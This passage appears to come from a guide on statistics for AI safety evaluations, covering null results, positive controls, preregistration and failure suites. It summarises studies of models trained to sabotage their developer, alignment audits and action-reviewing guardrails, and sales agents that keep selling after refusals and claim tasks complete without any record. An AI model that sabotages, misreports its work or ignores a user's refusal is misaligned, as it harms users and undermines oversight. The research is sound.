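| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
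| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On deception, the winner did no better than a method from the middle of the leaderboard, and the method near the bottom was significantly worse than no training, even though it had closed a little of the headroom on the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may have offered no further useful signal, that such small models may have reached their limit, or that progress may have continued too slowly for the test to detect. Luck in the selection would produce the same pattern. Four methods on each of two failures are too few to distinguish these explanations, but the table is a good reason not to treat 82% as much safer than 70%.

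Searching on a single benchmark was riskier still. In one such search on prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on the benchmark used in the search. On three other benchmarks, it closed 69.4%, 2.0% and −11.9%. The method could work elsewhere, but nobody could have predicted where from the first score.

### Comparing the agents with people

The August study also has a human baseline. The researchers collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The researchers then implemented each idea faithfully, trained the model with three random seeds and scored the result the same way as the agents' methods.

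On all seven failures, the agents' best method closed more headroom than the best human idea, and it took them 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. The size of the lead depends on what is being compared. For deception, Anthropic's summary gives two comparisons:

| Comparison on deception | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Best method against best idea | 82% | about 68% |
| Average of each run's best method against average of all ideas | 85% | 20% |

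The summary describes the first lead as "20% better", which is a relative difference. It matches the 68% that a chart in the full study shows for one of the human ideas, so the lead is 14 percentage points. The second lead is 65 points, but it compares two different kinds of average. The 85% averages the winning attempts from several runs, each picked from many, while the 20% averages all six human ideas. The comparable number for the agents would be the average of all their attempts, which must be lower than 85%.

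Even comparing the best agent result with the best human result favours the agents. The agents' best came from about 160 attempts and the humans' from six, so the agents had more chances to get lucky. More importantly, the agents saw a score after each attempt and could improve the next one, while the people could not revise their ideas. The geometric mean makes this a bigger disadvantage, because an idea that helps on two benchmarks and leaves the third unchanged scores zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, though a researcher who had seen those results might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

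Chen and colleagues say this is why they don't regard it as a direct comparison. They read it as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, and the data support that reading. The April study had the opposite limitation. Its two researchers could revise their work for a week, but they were tuning four existing methods, not inventing new ones. Neither study shows how well people would do with new ideas, repeated attempts and the same number of scores.

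### How a released model changes the reading of 65%

The August researchers also tried the approach on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that was slightly more capable than Sonnet and had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could only create training data, not invent training methods. It worked on ten failures at once and used Petri for scoring. Its best solution from more than 50 attempts used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score.

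The automated method closed 65% of the gap, and the released Claude Opus 4.8, which had been through the full production process, closed 72%. The method therefore got about nine tenths as far as the company's own training (65/72). Of the 35 points it left, 7 are known to be achievable, and production training did not gain the other 28 either. Without the released model's score, a reader might assume that a better method could close the whole remaining third.

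This makes the automated result look more impressive and the perfect score look less like a practical target. But the 72% isn't an upper bound, since a different method could beat it.

The comparison also favours Sonnet because it chose its best solution using the same kind of audit that produced the 65%. That score probably includes some luck and some fitting to the audit. Anthropic had to train the released model for much more than these ten failures, including behaviour the audit doesn't measure. The nine-tenths figure therefore applies to the audit, and Chen and colleagues caution that the finding doesn't extend to alignment in general.

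Two similar runs on open models show how much the constraints on a method affect the share of the gap it can close. The untrained models were already close to safe on most of the ten behaviours, and with a plain geometric mean, a single unchanged behaviour would have made the score zero. The researchers instead took the geometric mean over only the behaviours that improved, then multiplied it by the fraction of the ten that had improved. A method that completely fixed one behaviour and left the other nine unchanged would score 10%.

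By this measure, the best accepted method closed 21.6% of the gap for GLM-4-32B and 38.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. Average Petri scores fell from 6.20 to 4.92 and from 6.54 to 4.30, respectively. The safest possible score is 1, so the scores moved about 25% and 40% of the distance to that score, and the choice of formula made little difference here.

A different method for GLM-4-32B closed 48.0% of the gap, more than twice the accepted method's share. The researchers rejected it because it refused harmless requests significantly more often than the untrained model did. Every other method that scored above 21.6% failed the same check. A report that gave only the share of the gap closed would have ranked a rejected method first.

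## Reporting negative and null results

Suppose the invented team tests both detectors on 100 Spanish answers, and the old one gets 73 right and the new one 71. If the team reports "no improvement in Spanish", some readers will conclude that the new detector doesn't help there, while others will wonder whether 100 answers were enough to tell. "We found no harmful behaviour" is ambiguous in the same way. The behaviour may be rare or the test may be unable to find it, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

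| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The method gives no useful gain | The whole interval on the difference lies below the smallest gain worth having |
| The two systems perform about equally well | The whole interval lies inside a margin set in advance |
| The harmful behaviour is rarer than a stated rate | An upper bound on the rate, and a known case that the test caught |
| The data cannot tell | The interval includes both no gain and a useful gain |

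### The interval and the smallest detectable effect

Suppose the two detectors disagree on 16 of the Spanish answers, with the old one right on nine and the new one right on seven. The new detector then scores 2 points lower, with a 95% interval for the difference from about −10 to +6. An eight-point gain like the one in English is therefore unlikely, but a gain of five points or a loss of nine would fit the data. The team should report that it can't tell which detector is better in Spanish.

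The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference a study would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. With 100 answers and this much disagreement, it is about 11 points. Detecting a four-point difference would take about 800 answers. The calculation is most useful before the test, when the team can still collect more answers. After the test, the interval is more informative because it reflects the data the team collected.

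*Outcome Monitors* (2026) studies how agents recover when a tool fails without an error message. In one comparison, agents completed 40 of 114 workflows after a localised warning and 43 after generic advice to be careful. The difference was −2.6 percentage points, with an interval from −11.4 to 6.1, and the minimum detectable effect was 18 percentage points. *Outcome Monitors* warns against reading any of its null results as evidence that two conditions are equivalent.

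Its estimates of minimum detectable effects may be too high, though. Another comparison had an interval of only ±5.3 points, which normally implies a minimum detectable effect of 7 or 8 points, but the paper's simulation gives 17. The simulation probably assumed more variation than the data contained.

### Showing that two systems perform about equally well

An evaluator who wants to claim equivalence chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. The evaluator has to choose it before seeing the results, because almost any result fits inside a wide enough margin. The usual test is whether the 90% interval on the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level. With a margin of ±3 points, the Spanish result fails, since its 90% interval runs from about −9 to +5.

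*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether scaffolds, the software that organises a model's work into steps, change the model's safety scores, using an equivalence margin of ±2 points. One scaffold, ReAct, had a statistically significant effect that was still small enough for the scores to count as equivalent. This is possible because a large study can detect differences too small to matter. Across separate benchmarks, only 4 of the 12 comparisons met the standard for equivalence.

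Averages can also hide large effects. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports that a scaffold using several agents was equivalent to no scaffold on average, but calls this result misleading. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the same scaffold lowered the safety score by 7.6 points. Another scaffold, which splits a task into parts, raised the average sycophancy score by about two points. With it, Claude Opus's share of safe answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. An average effect close to zero is therefore poor evidence that a change is harmless for any one model.

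### When a test finds no failures

If 300 independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. By the rule of three, the upper 95% bound on the rate after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3/*n*. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the failure rate at which *n* trials would produce no failures only 5% of the time. For 300 trials, it is 0.99%.

The trials have to be independent, and test prompts often aren't, because many are variations on a few templates. If 300 prompts come in 30 groups of ten, and the correlation within groups is 0.1, they carry about as much information as 158 independent prompts. The bound then rises to about 1.9%. This is a rough correction, and a statistical model of the groups would be better.

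The report also has to state what counts as a trial. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur uses Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2 as an example. Four of 328 prompts produced a response that the evaluators judged more harmful than a fixed refusal, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore can't work out the rate per response, which matters because users receive individual responses.

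### How far a clean result should shift belief

Kaur asks how much a clean test should change someone's mind. Suppose a model either has a harm rate of *p*, which would be too high, or an acceptable rate of *rp*, where *r* is a fraction such as one half. After *n* prompts with no harm:

new odds of the high rate = old odds × [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)]^*n*

An evaluation that finds no harmful responses can be strong evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a model gives no harmful response to any of them, and that harm rates of 1% and 0.5% seemed equally likely beforehand. The result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.07, so its probability falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates were instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the multiplier would be 0.77, and the probability of the higher rate would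 fall only to about 44%.

Kaur turns the formula round to find how many clean prompts each claim needs, with *r* set to one half:

| Claim after a clean run | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the higher rate halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A model with this harm rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
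| Odds fall to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Any limit on the number of prompts therefore limits what a clean result can show. A clean run of at most 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds if the harm rate in question is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur recommends that evaluators of such rare harms state this limit and rely on other kinds of evidence rather than a bigger benchmark.

Comparing two models' harm rates takes more data than bounding the harm rate of one. To detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power, an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model. An evaluator using AdvBench would detect it only 23% of the time, so two models with similar AdvBench scores could easily have harm rates that differ by a factor of two.

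Kaur claims in the abstract that, for common enough harms, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure and outweighs it. This claim needs care because the two results don't always conflict. At a harm rate of 1%, a model should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and at 0.5% about 2.6 times, so a single failure, like a clean run, favours a lower rate. Kaur acknowledges this in the body of the paper. With 520 prompts, a clean run is stronger evidence than a failure that points the other way only when the rate in question is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. A reproduced failure also proves that the model can produce the harm, which no number of clean runs can disprove.

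Kaur says the mathematics is old, and the harm rates are assumptions. The formula also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled the real requests. The comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmark prompts resemble real attacks, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of those.

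### Positive controls

A clean result means little if the test would also have passed a dangerous model. Kaur's formula can quantify this if *p* is replaced with the share of dangerous models that a testing campaign would catch, and *rp* with the share of acceptable models that it would wrongly flag. If a hypothetical campaign catches 90% and wrongly flags 10%, one clean attempt cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of their previous value. If it wrongly flags 85%, a clean attempt only cuts them to two thirds. So an attack's success rate isn't enough, and the evaluator also needs to run the same campaign on a model known to be dangerous and on one known to be acceptable.

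Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's alignment audit on two benign models and three models trained to sabotage the company. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide the sabotage. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither benign model.

This is good evidence that the audit can catch open sabotage, but five models are too few to measure how reliably. An audit that caught only 37% of openly sabotaging models would still catch three out of three 5% of the time. The experiment also can't show how well the audit would detect a model that conceals its aims, which is the more worrying case.

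The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models sabotage safety research when they work as assistants inside an AI company (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). It found no confirmed sabotage, so it had no real cases with which to tune its automated grader and relied on people reading the transcripts. Models trained to sabotage could have provided examples, although their sabotage may look different from sabotage that arises without such training.

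Evaluators can also test their statistics on simulated data before they run any model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested each main statistic twice, once on data with no effect and once on data with an effect of known size. The simulations led the researchers to reject a simple count of misaligned answers as their main measure.

A positive control can fail. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes one in which researchers disabled a direction in a small language model's activations, expecting this to hurt predictions of a given concept more than other predictions. The reverse happened for 93% of the concepts in one of four settings and for 19% in another. The researchers used the control only in the two settings where it worked, and they note that its detection rates there, 79% and 100%, depend on that choice.

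When everything fails a strict test, the control should be a case that ought to pass. *SteerCheck* (2026), an audit of methods that steer a model by altering its activations, specified such cases in advance and showed that they could pass in two model families, but none still passed under a slightly more cautious statistical analysis.

A study can pass its positive control and still be too small to detect the effect it is testing for. In *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a paper on modelling emotion in audio, the controls worked for individual participants, but 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. Only a power calculation revealed this. The effect planted as a positive control should therefore be about as small as the smallest effect that matters.

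### A trial of novices in a biology laboratory

Written tests are the usual way to assess whether chatbots could help an amateur make a virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) instead put 153 people with little laboratory experience in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

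The main endpoint was completing three tasks that model the core steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Using the models could thus have reduced the completion rate by about three quarters, or it could have more than doubled it.

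The trial was too small because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given 90% power. At the completion rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The null result still rules out some large absolute increases. The counts imply that the difference between the groups was between about −10 and +7 percentage points, which excludes both the 22-point rise in the plan and the 15-point rise (from 12% to 27%) that experts and experienced forecasters had predicted. In relative terms, however, both expectations were for slightly more than a doubling, which is still inside the interval for the relative effect. The trial is therefore somewhat reassuring about the total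 number of people who could succeed, but it is much less informative about how much language models multiply a small chance of success.

Other results point towards a benefit. With language models, 68.8% of people completed the cell culture task, compared with 55.3% without, and they finished about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people reached the step with language models than without. In a model fitted after the trial to pool all the tasks, access multiplied success on a typical task by an estimated 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the true figure is above 1.

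The pooled estimate uses more of the data, but the researchers turned to it after seeing how few people finished, so it should count for less than a planned analysis. Together, the results suggest a modest benefit but don't establish one, and they don't support the claim that language models didn't help. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models did not "substantially" increase completion, which is true in percentage points but too strong for the ratio.

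The trial's results are also limited to the people and models it tested. It ran from June to August 2025, mostly with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for help. People with more practice, or with the much stronger models of 2026, might have done better, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also provides no evidence about experienced biologists.

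The result doesn't extend to biology tasks on a computer either. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (2.63 to 6.87). The two studies are compatible because finding the right answer is easier than carrying out weeks of practical work, and the effect in the computer study was clear enough to measure.

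### Six safety failures against one

In *PresenceBench*, Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of giving a chatbot a description of the user's current state, such as how focused or overloaded they are, and instructions for adapting to it. Human reviewers found six serious safety failures in 72 cases with the description and instructions, and one in 72 without.

The difference is 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +15.7 and a p-value of 0.116. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues rightly call the result hypothesis-generating and claim neither that the feature reduces safety nor that it doesn't. "No significant effect on safety" would have been true, but many readers would have taken it to mean that the feature is safe, even though most of the interval lies on the side of harm.

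The researchers also suggest that a chatbot told its user is overloaded might soften an instruction to seek urgent medical care. This possible cause of harm makes the imbalance worth following up. If the true rates match those observed, about 150 cases per condition would give a roughly 80% chance of detecting the difference, so a follow-up would take fairly little work. It should use more scenarios as well as more answers.

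### Robots that avoid harm by failing

A method can also appear to improve safety because it stops the system from working. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Runtime Feedback Through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained robot control models on corrections from a safety module that steers the arm away from obstacles. The method worked on tasks with stationary obstacles. They then ran a pilot on tasks near a stove or candle, where the robot receives a penalty for each step that its gripper or an object spends too close to the hazard.

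On one pilot task, the success rate stayed at 48%. On another, it fell from 48% to 8%, and the hazard cost also fell because the robot was failing the task rather than handling objects more safely. In most starting positions the object was already in the danger zone, so a module that pulls the arm away from the hazard also pulls it away from the object. The pilot failed a preregistered test, so the researchers did not train a model for these tasks.

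Cui and colleagues describe the paper's other negative result less accurately. On moving obstacles, the trained model did better than the original in six cases, worse in three and the same in 27. With only nine cases that differ, even an eight-to-one split would barely be significant. They call the comparison inconclusive in one place but write elsewhere that the method "fails to transfer", although the data don't show whether it transfers.

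In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), a robot attempted a dangerous action in all 15 trials and completed the harm in four. The other 11 attempts failed because the robot was clumsy, so "no harm in 73% of trials" would describe its safety poorly. A robot with a better arm might well do more damage. Evaluators therefore need to record why a run ended without harm.

### Why failed methods go unpublished

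Failures like these are often hard to find in print. Writing up a failed method takes weeks, and reviewers may blame the team's execution, so the team may prefer to start on the next idea. A company may also not want to publicize that a safety method didn't work on its product.

Selective publication exaggerates the size of published gains. Suppose many teams test a method that truly adds two points. Each team uses 200 answers, with the same amount of disagreement as in the Spanish example. A measured gain must be at least about 5.5 points to be statistically significant, and only about one team in ten would measure a gain that large. If only those teams publish, readers will see an average gain of about seven points.

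Nobody knows how common selective reporting is in machine learning. The field has no general register of planned experiments like those for clinical trials, so it is hard to compare what researchers tried with what they published. The evidence is mostly indirect. In the scaffolding study, three of five directional predictions were wrong, and the author suspects, but can't prove, that many published findings in the area wouldn't survive preregistration. One study can't establish a rate, but it shows how much the record would change if researchers published only the predictions that worked.

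Some groups publish their failures. Google DeepMind did so for its sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic did so for an alignment method that brought no clear gain on a production model. But even published safety results often lack the details needed to assess a null result. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one harm measure reported with exact counts of both failures and trials.

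### What preregistration costs and buys

To preregister a study, researchers file a dated plan before they see the results. The plan states the prediction, the main measure, the sample size and the rule for deciding whether the prediction held. Preregistration doesn't force anyone to publish, but it makes an unpublished result easier to notice and stops researchers from presenting a lucky secondary finding as their original aim.

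Preregistration also makes some null results usable. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* could claim equivalence only because the margin had been registered in advance. The paper wrongly predicted that scaffolds would not affect TruthfulQA scores, and one scaffold lowered the score by 19.5 points. That scaffold turned out to be dropping the multiple-choice options before the model saw the question. Because this explanation was not part of the original plan, a second experiment was registered to test it, with 18 checks that it could fail. The explanation fully passed 15 and partly passed three.

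A plan doesn't catch every mistake. A bug in the program that read the models' answers created a false 48-point gap on one benchmark, and the author found it only by reading the raw answers.

The main drawback of preregistration is that researchers later learn things that make parts of the plan look foolish. Zhang and colleagues had registered a prediction about agents that face faults such as duplicate records in ComtradeBench. Their improved test removes duplicates before scoring, so duplicates couldn't affect its result. They therefore ran an extra experiment with the registered version of the test, using 20 runs per condition on each of three models, and applied the original rule. The prediction held, but only on parts of the old grader's score that don't measure whether the data are correct. The submitted data were equally correct with and without the faults, so reporting only that the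 prediction was confirmed would have misled readers.

Researchers can change a registered plan if they say what they changed and when. After their trial, Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because the materials they had supplied made the original mark unrealistic. They did this before anyone analysing the data knew which group each person was in, so they couldn't have chosen the new mark to favour either group. The change affected the main endpoint, so it would look suspicious without a date. They also registered their detailed statistical plan after the trial began but before the analysts knew the groups.

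A single dated page is probably enough for a small team. The invented team could write down that its main measure is accuracy on 800 Spanish answers, that gains below three points don't matter, and that it will publish the result whatever it is.

### When critics blame the implementation

Any negative result invites the objection that a better team would have made the method work. The objection is sometimes right. A method can fail because of a bug, a bad setting or too little practice, and readers can't rule these out from a low score. The evaluator should therefore document enough effort for a critic to point to something specific that was missing:

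- Evidence that the implementation works somewhere, ideally by reproducing a published success. This is a positive control for the method itself.
- How many versions and settings the team tried, how it chose between them, and how much time and computing it used, with the same figures for the method's rivals.
- Who did the work, and whether somebody who knows the method well checked it.
- A sample of failed runs, read by a person, with the cause of each failure. Crashes, cut-off prompts and misread answers need fixing and rerunning before the score counts against the method.
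- Obvious improvements that the team did not try.
- The code and the raw results.

Cui and colleagues report much of this. When they moved their method to a second robot model, they tried several strengths for the part that preserves existing good behaviour, and report that settings from 0 to 0.3 failed their check while 0.5 passed. The method couldn't run on a third model, which produces its actions in an incompatible form, so they list that model as unsuitable rather than as a failure of the method. They also skipped the full test of a rival safety system near stoves and candles. In both trial runs, the rival's vision model had identified the hazard as a black wine bottle, so the scores would mostly have measured that mistake.

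Documenting what was tried narrows a null result to a claim like "twelve versions, tuned for two weeks by people who had reproduced the original result, gave no useful gain here". It can't prove that no version of the method would work. A critic who still blames the implementation should then name the change that would have helped, so that somebody can test it.

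## Building and reporting a failure suite

Many safety reports illustrate a system's failures with a few striking transcripts. A transcript can prove that a failure is possible, but readers can't tell how many runs the author searched to find it, or whether another system would have failed on the same case. A random sample of real use can estimate how often a failure happens, but if the failure is rare, even thousands of conversations may contain only one or two examples. A failure suite has enough failures of each kind to compare systems, but it doesn't show how common those failures are.

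The invented team could build a suite from the 60 answers that its old detector mislabelled:

1. Collect the failures. The team saves each answer with its correct label, the detector's verdict and the settings of the run.
2. Group them by mechanism, meaning the reason the detector went wrong. One group might be honest answers that hedge so much that they look evasive.
3. Write a selection rule that would lead somebody else to the same cases. "Every answer mislabelled on the first test run" is such a rule, but "the most interesting mistakes" isn't.
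4. Freeze the set and publish a hash of its files, which is a short code computed from their contents that changes if anyone edits them.
5. Attach a check that a stranger can rerun, such as a script that compares verdicts with the correct labels.
6. Run the old detector, the new one and the keyword rule on the set, and report the number of errors in each group.

### Confirming that the system failed

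Some recorded failures are caused by faults in the test, so Dong and colleagues diagnosed each failure in their audit of computer-use agents in two steps. They first asked whether the task, the grader or the agent was at fault, or whether the evidence was too thin to decide. If the agent was at fault, they then asked at what stage it went wrong. They confirmed that the agent caused 122 of the 150 failures, so a suite built from all 150 would have included 28 cases where the task or grader was at fault or the cause was undecided.

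Of the 122 confirmed failures, 48 came from not checking or noticing the result of an action, 43 from bad planning and 17 from carrying out a reasonable plan badly. The other 14 were ambiguous or fitted none of these groups. The most common single mistake was repeating an action that had no effect, which happened in 36 cases. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen still showed "No Results".

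A long run can contain many mistakes, so Dong and colleagues classified each run by the earliest mistake that made it fail. This is hard to do consistently, even with a written rule. Two language models that labelled all 150 runs agreed fairly well on who was at fault (a kappa of 0.71) but only moderately on the stage (0.41). The count for each group is therefore less certain than the total.

A developer can make the same check on a surprising score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a score of 0.868 on hateful content, compared with 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows. It left the score in the table and explained the fault in a note.

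OpenAI grouped coding sessions that its monitor had flagged for misbehaviour by what the user was doing and what the model did wrong. After human review, the groups covered 86.4% of the flagged cases. A suite should keep a group for the remaining cases, because dropping them would hide unfamiliar kinds of failure.

### Selecting cases for coverage

In *R2A-Sales*, Qin and Zhao (2026) tested whether AI sales agents follow rules that they can apply correctly when asked directly. The eight models they compared gave compliant answers to 90% to 99% of single questions about a rule. In simulated sales conversations with the same rules, the models reached a safe ending without a serious violation in only 3% to 17% of cases. Of 10,944 conversations, including some run with altered prompts, 8,815 ended in an unsafe failure.

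Qin and Zhao chose six conversations to show in detail. They wanted each to illustrate a different part of the scoring, so they did not pick the most vivid or severe failures:

- An agent applied a rule correctly when asked, then carried on selling after the customer had refused.
- An agent repeated the same wording about activating a trial for five turns, including after a refusal.
- An agent described something as complete when the system had no record of it.
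- An agent handed the customer over to a human six times but never ended the conversation.
- An agent repeated the customer's own refusal, which a looser version of the score counted as a safe ending.
- An agent produced output that the software couldn't read.

The transcript of the echoed refusal is unremarkable, but it explains a large scoring error. On the looser score, the small model Qwen3-8B looked the safest of the eight models, with 21.4% safe endings, but all of those endings repeated something the customer had said. When Qin and Zhao stopped crediting echoes unless a successful tool action backed them up, the score fell to 3.0%.

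Choosing examples for coverage, however, distorts the proportions of the different failures. Two of the six examples involve pressing on after a refusal, but this behaviour accounts for 80% (7,698 of 9,632) of the conversations that failed even the looser score. Unreadable output is one of the six examples, although it and similar technical failures make up only 2.3% of all conversations. The full counts should therefore appear next to the examples.

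The 10,944 conversations provide less evidence than the same number of independent conversations would, because they come from only 19 situations, each in 48 wordings, run under 12 configurations. In every situation the rules forbid or restrict what the agent is under pressure to do, so the 81% failure rate doesn't apply to sales conversations in general.

Qin and Zhao froze their files with hashes but had not yet released them, because they were still reviewing the licences. The hashes can show that nobody has changed the cases, but outsiders can't rerun the test without the files. The scoring also needs an outside check, because a language model identifies many of the violations and Qin and Zhao give no figures for how often people agree with it.

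### Checking the final state of the computer

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) uses checks that need no judgement about what the agent said or intended. It adapts 40 OSWorld tasks into 45 new versions by changing the computer's files or settings but not the instruction. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, but the browser history now also contains other sites. The check tests whether the YouTube entries are gone and the others are still there. Other checks compare file hashes, folder permissions or settings before and after the run.

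A check on the final state can miss harm that leaves no trace, such as an agent copying a private file and then deleting the copy. An evaluator worried about such behaviour also needs a log of the agent's actions.

The suite used only tasks that the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could complete in their original form. This makes it easier to separate carelessness from lack of skill. The agent reached the stated goal in all 45 modified tasks, but in 17 of them it broke a safety condition on the way.

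Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then added a guardrail, a second model that reviews each action before the agent takes it. Unsafe completions fell from 37.8% to 33.3%, and safe completions stayed at 62.2%. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one, stopped another unsafe run, and stopped one run that had been safe. Three changed runs are too few to show whether the guardrail helps.

They had chosen this guardrail, based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, because it did best on a separate set of 324 proposed actions. It classified 79.9% of them correctly as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The results for two groups in that set show why a single total isn't enough:

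| Source of the proposed actions | Number | Guardrail accuracy | Accuracy of allowing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary OSWorld runs | 49 | 100% | 100% |
| Runs on the modified tasks | 58 | 50.0% | 53.4% |

The last column can be calculated from the number of actions with each label. On actions from the modified tasks, the best guardrail was no more accurate than a rule that never intervenes and so catches no unsafe actions. This makes the guardrail's small effect in full runs much less surprising.

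### Reporting finished and unsafe runs

In *SafeStage*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 97 simulated tasks for robot arms. In 27 tasks the danger is there from the start, such as a bottle standing on the coffee can that the robot has to move. In 40 the danger arises during the movement, and in 30 it lies in how the robot leaves things, such as an orange that rolls off its plate. They kept a task only if the robot had both a safe way and a direct but unsafe way to finish it.

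They tested four robot control models with three kinds of instruction. The first named only the task, the second added a general request to be safe, and the third described the particular hazard and what to do about it. Each model attempted each task 30 times per instruction, so each row below covers 11,640 runs.

| Instruction | Finished safely | Finished but broke the safety requirement | Did not finish |
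|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 9.84% | 23.90% | 66.26% |
| General request to be safe | 10.11% | 23.57% | 66.32% |
| Specific hazard described | 5.91% | 16.11% | 77.98% |

With the task-only instruction, 23.90% of all runs, or 71% of finished runs, completed the task while breaking its safety requirement.

Describing the hazard made the results worse overall. Unsafe completions (the middle column) fell mainly because the robots finished fewer tasks, so that drop alone doesn't show an improvement. Safe completions fell too, and the share of runs that broke a safety requirement, whether or not the robot finished the task, rose from 69.7% to 71.6%.

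The effect varied between groups. Violations during the movement rose from 67.9% to 77.9%, while violations in the final state fell from 52.1% to 45.7%. Safe completions fell even in the final-state group, from 5.6% to 4.3%. The longer instructions may have confused models that were used to short commands, so the result is weak evidence about robots that understand language better.

SafeStage's automatic checks appear reliable. On 240 videos, people agreed with 95.8% of the violations the checks reported, and the checks caught 98.8% of the violations people saw. Each task has only one safety requirement, though, so a robot could cause another kind of damage and still count as safe.

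### What a suite can't show about real use

Results from a failure suite apply to the tasks in the suite, but readers often misread them as estimates of how often a system fails in use. The 23.90% in SafeStage, for example, is a rate for tasks that researchers designed to have a tempting unsafe shortcut. A home or factory might have far fewer such situations, and the suite doesn't measure how many.

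According to its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI introduced "Production Benchmarks", a set of difficult conversations based on real use, because its older test of forbidden content had become too easy to show progress. The GPT-5.5 card says that OpenAI built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

The same card gives a much lower estimate for ordinary use. On the difficult set, GPT-5.5 gave an unacceptable response in 17.8% of harassment cases. OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of turns in ordinary conversations would break its harassment policy, roughly one three-hundredth of that rate. To get this estimate, it took recent GPT-5.4 conversations, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply and labelled the replies automatically. OpenAI calls the method experimental and says the estimates are sometimes significantly biased.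 The estimates also leave out the other safeguards around the model, which should reduce the rate further.

The 17.8% rate can help a developer see whether the next model handles hard cases better. At the 0.056% rate, a service with a million turns a day would produce about 560 such responses daily before other safeguards.

Scores on a difficult set can fall even when a model gets better for real users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly worse than its predecessor on a set about unhealthy emotional dependence, 0.785 compared with 0.812. The new model did better in early tests with real users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the improvement. The difficult conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from earlier models, so a model could get worse at recovering from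 such replies while improving in ordinary conversations.

The cards give little information about how OpenAI chose the cases. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, complained that the GPT-5.1 card explains almost nothing about the benchmarks beyond the category names. Even if the conversations must stay private, a developer could publish the selection rule, the number of cases in each category and which model's failures the cases came from.

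### Regression to the mean

If a team selects cases because the old model failed on them, almost any new model will look better. Some of the old model's failures were bad luck, and it would get those cases right on a second attempt. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which cases selected for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one next time.

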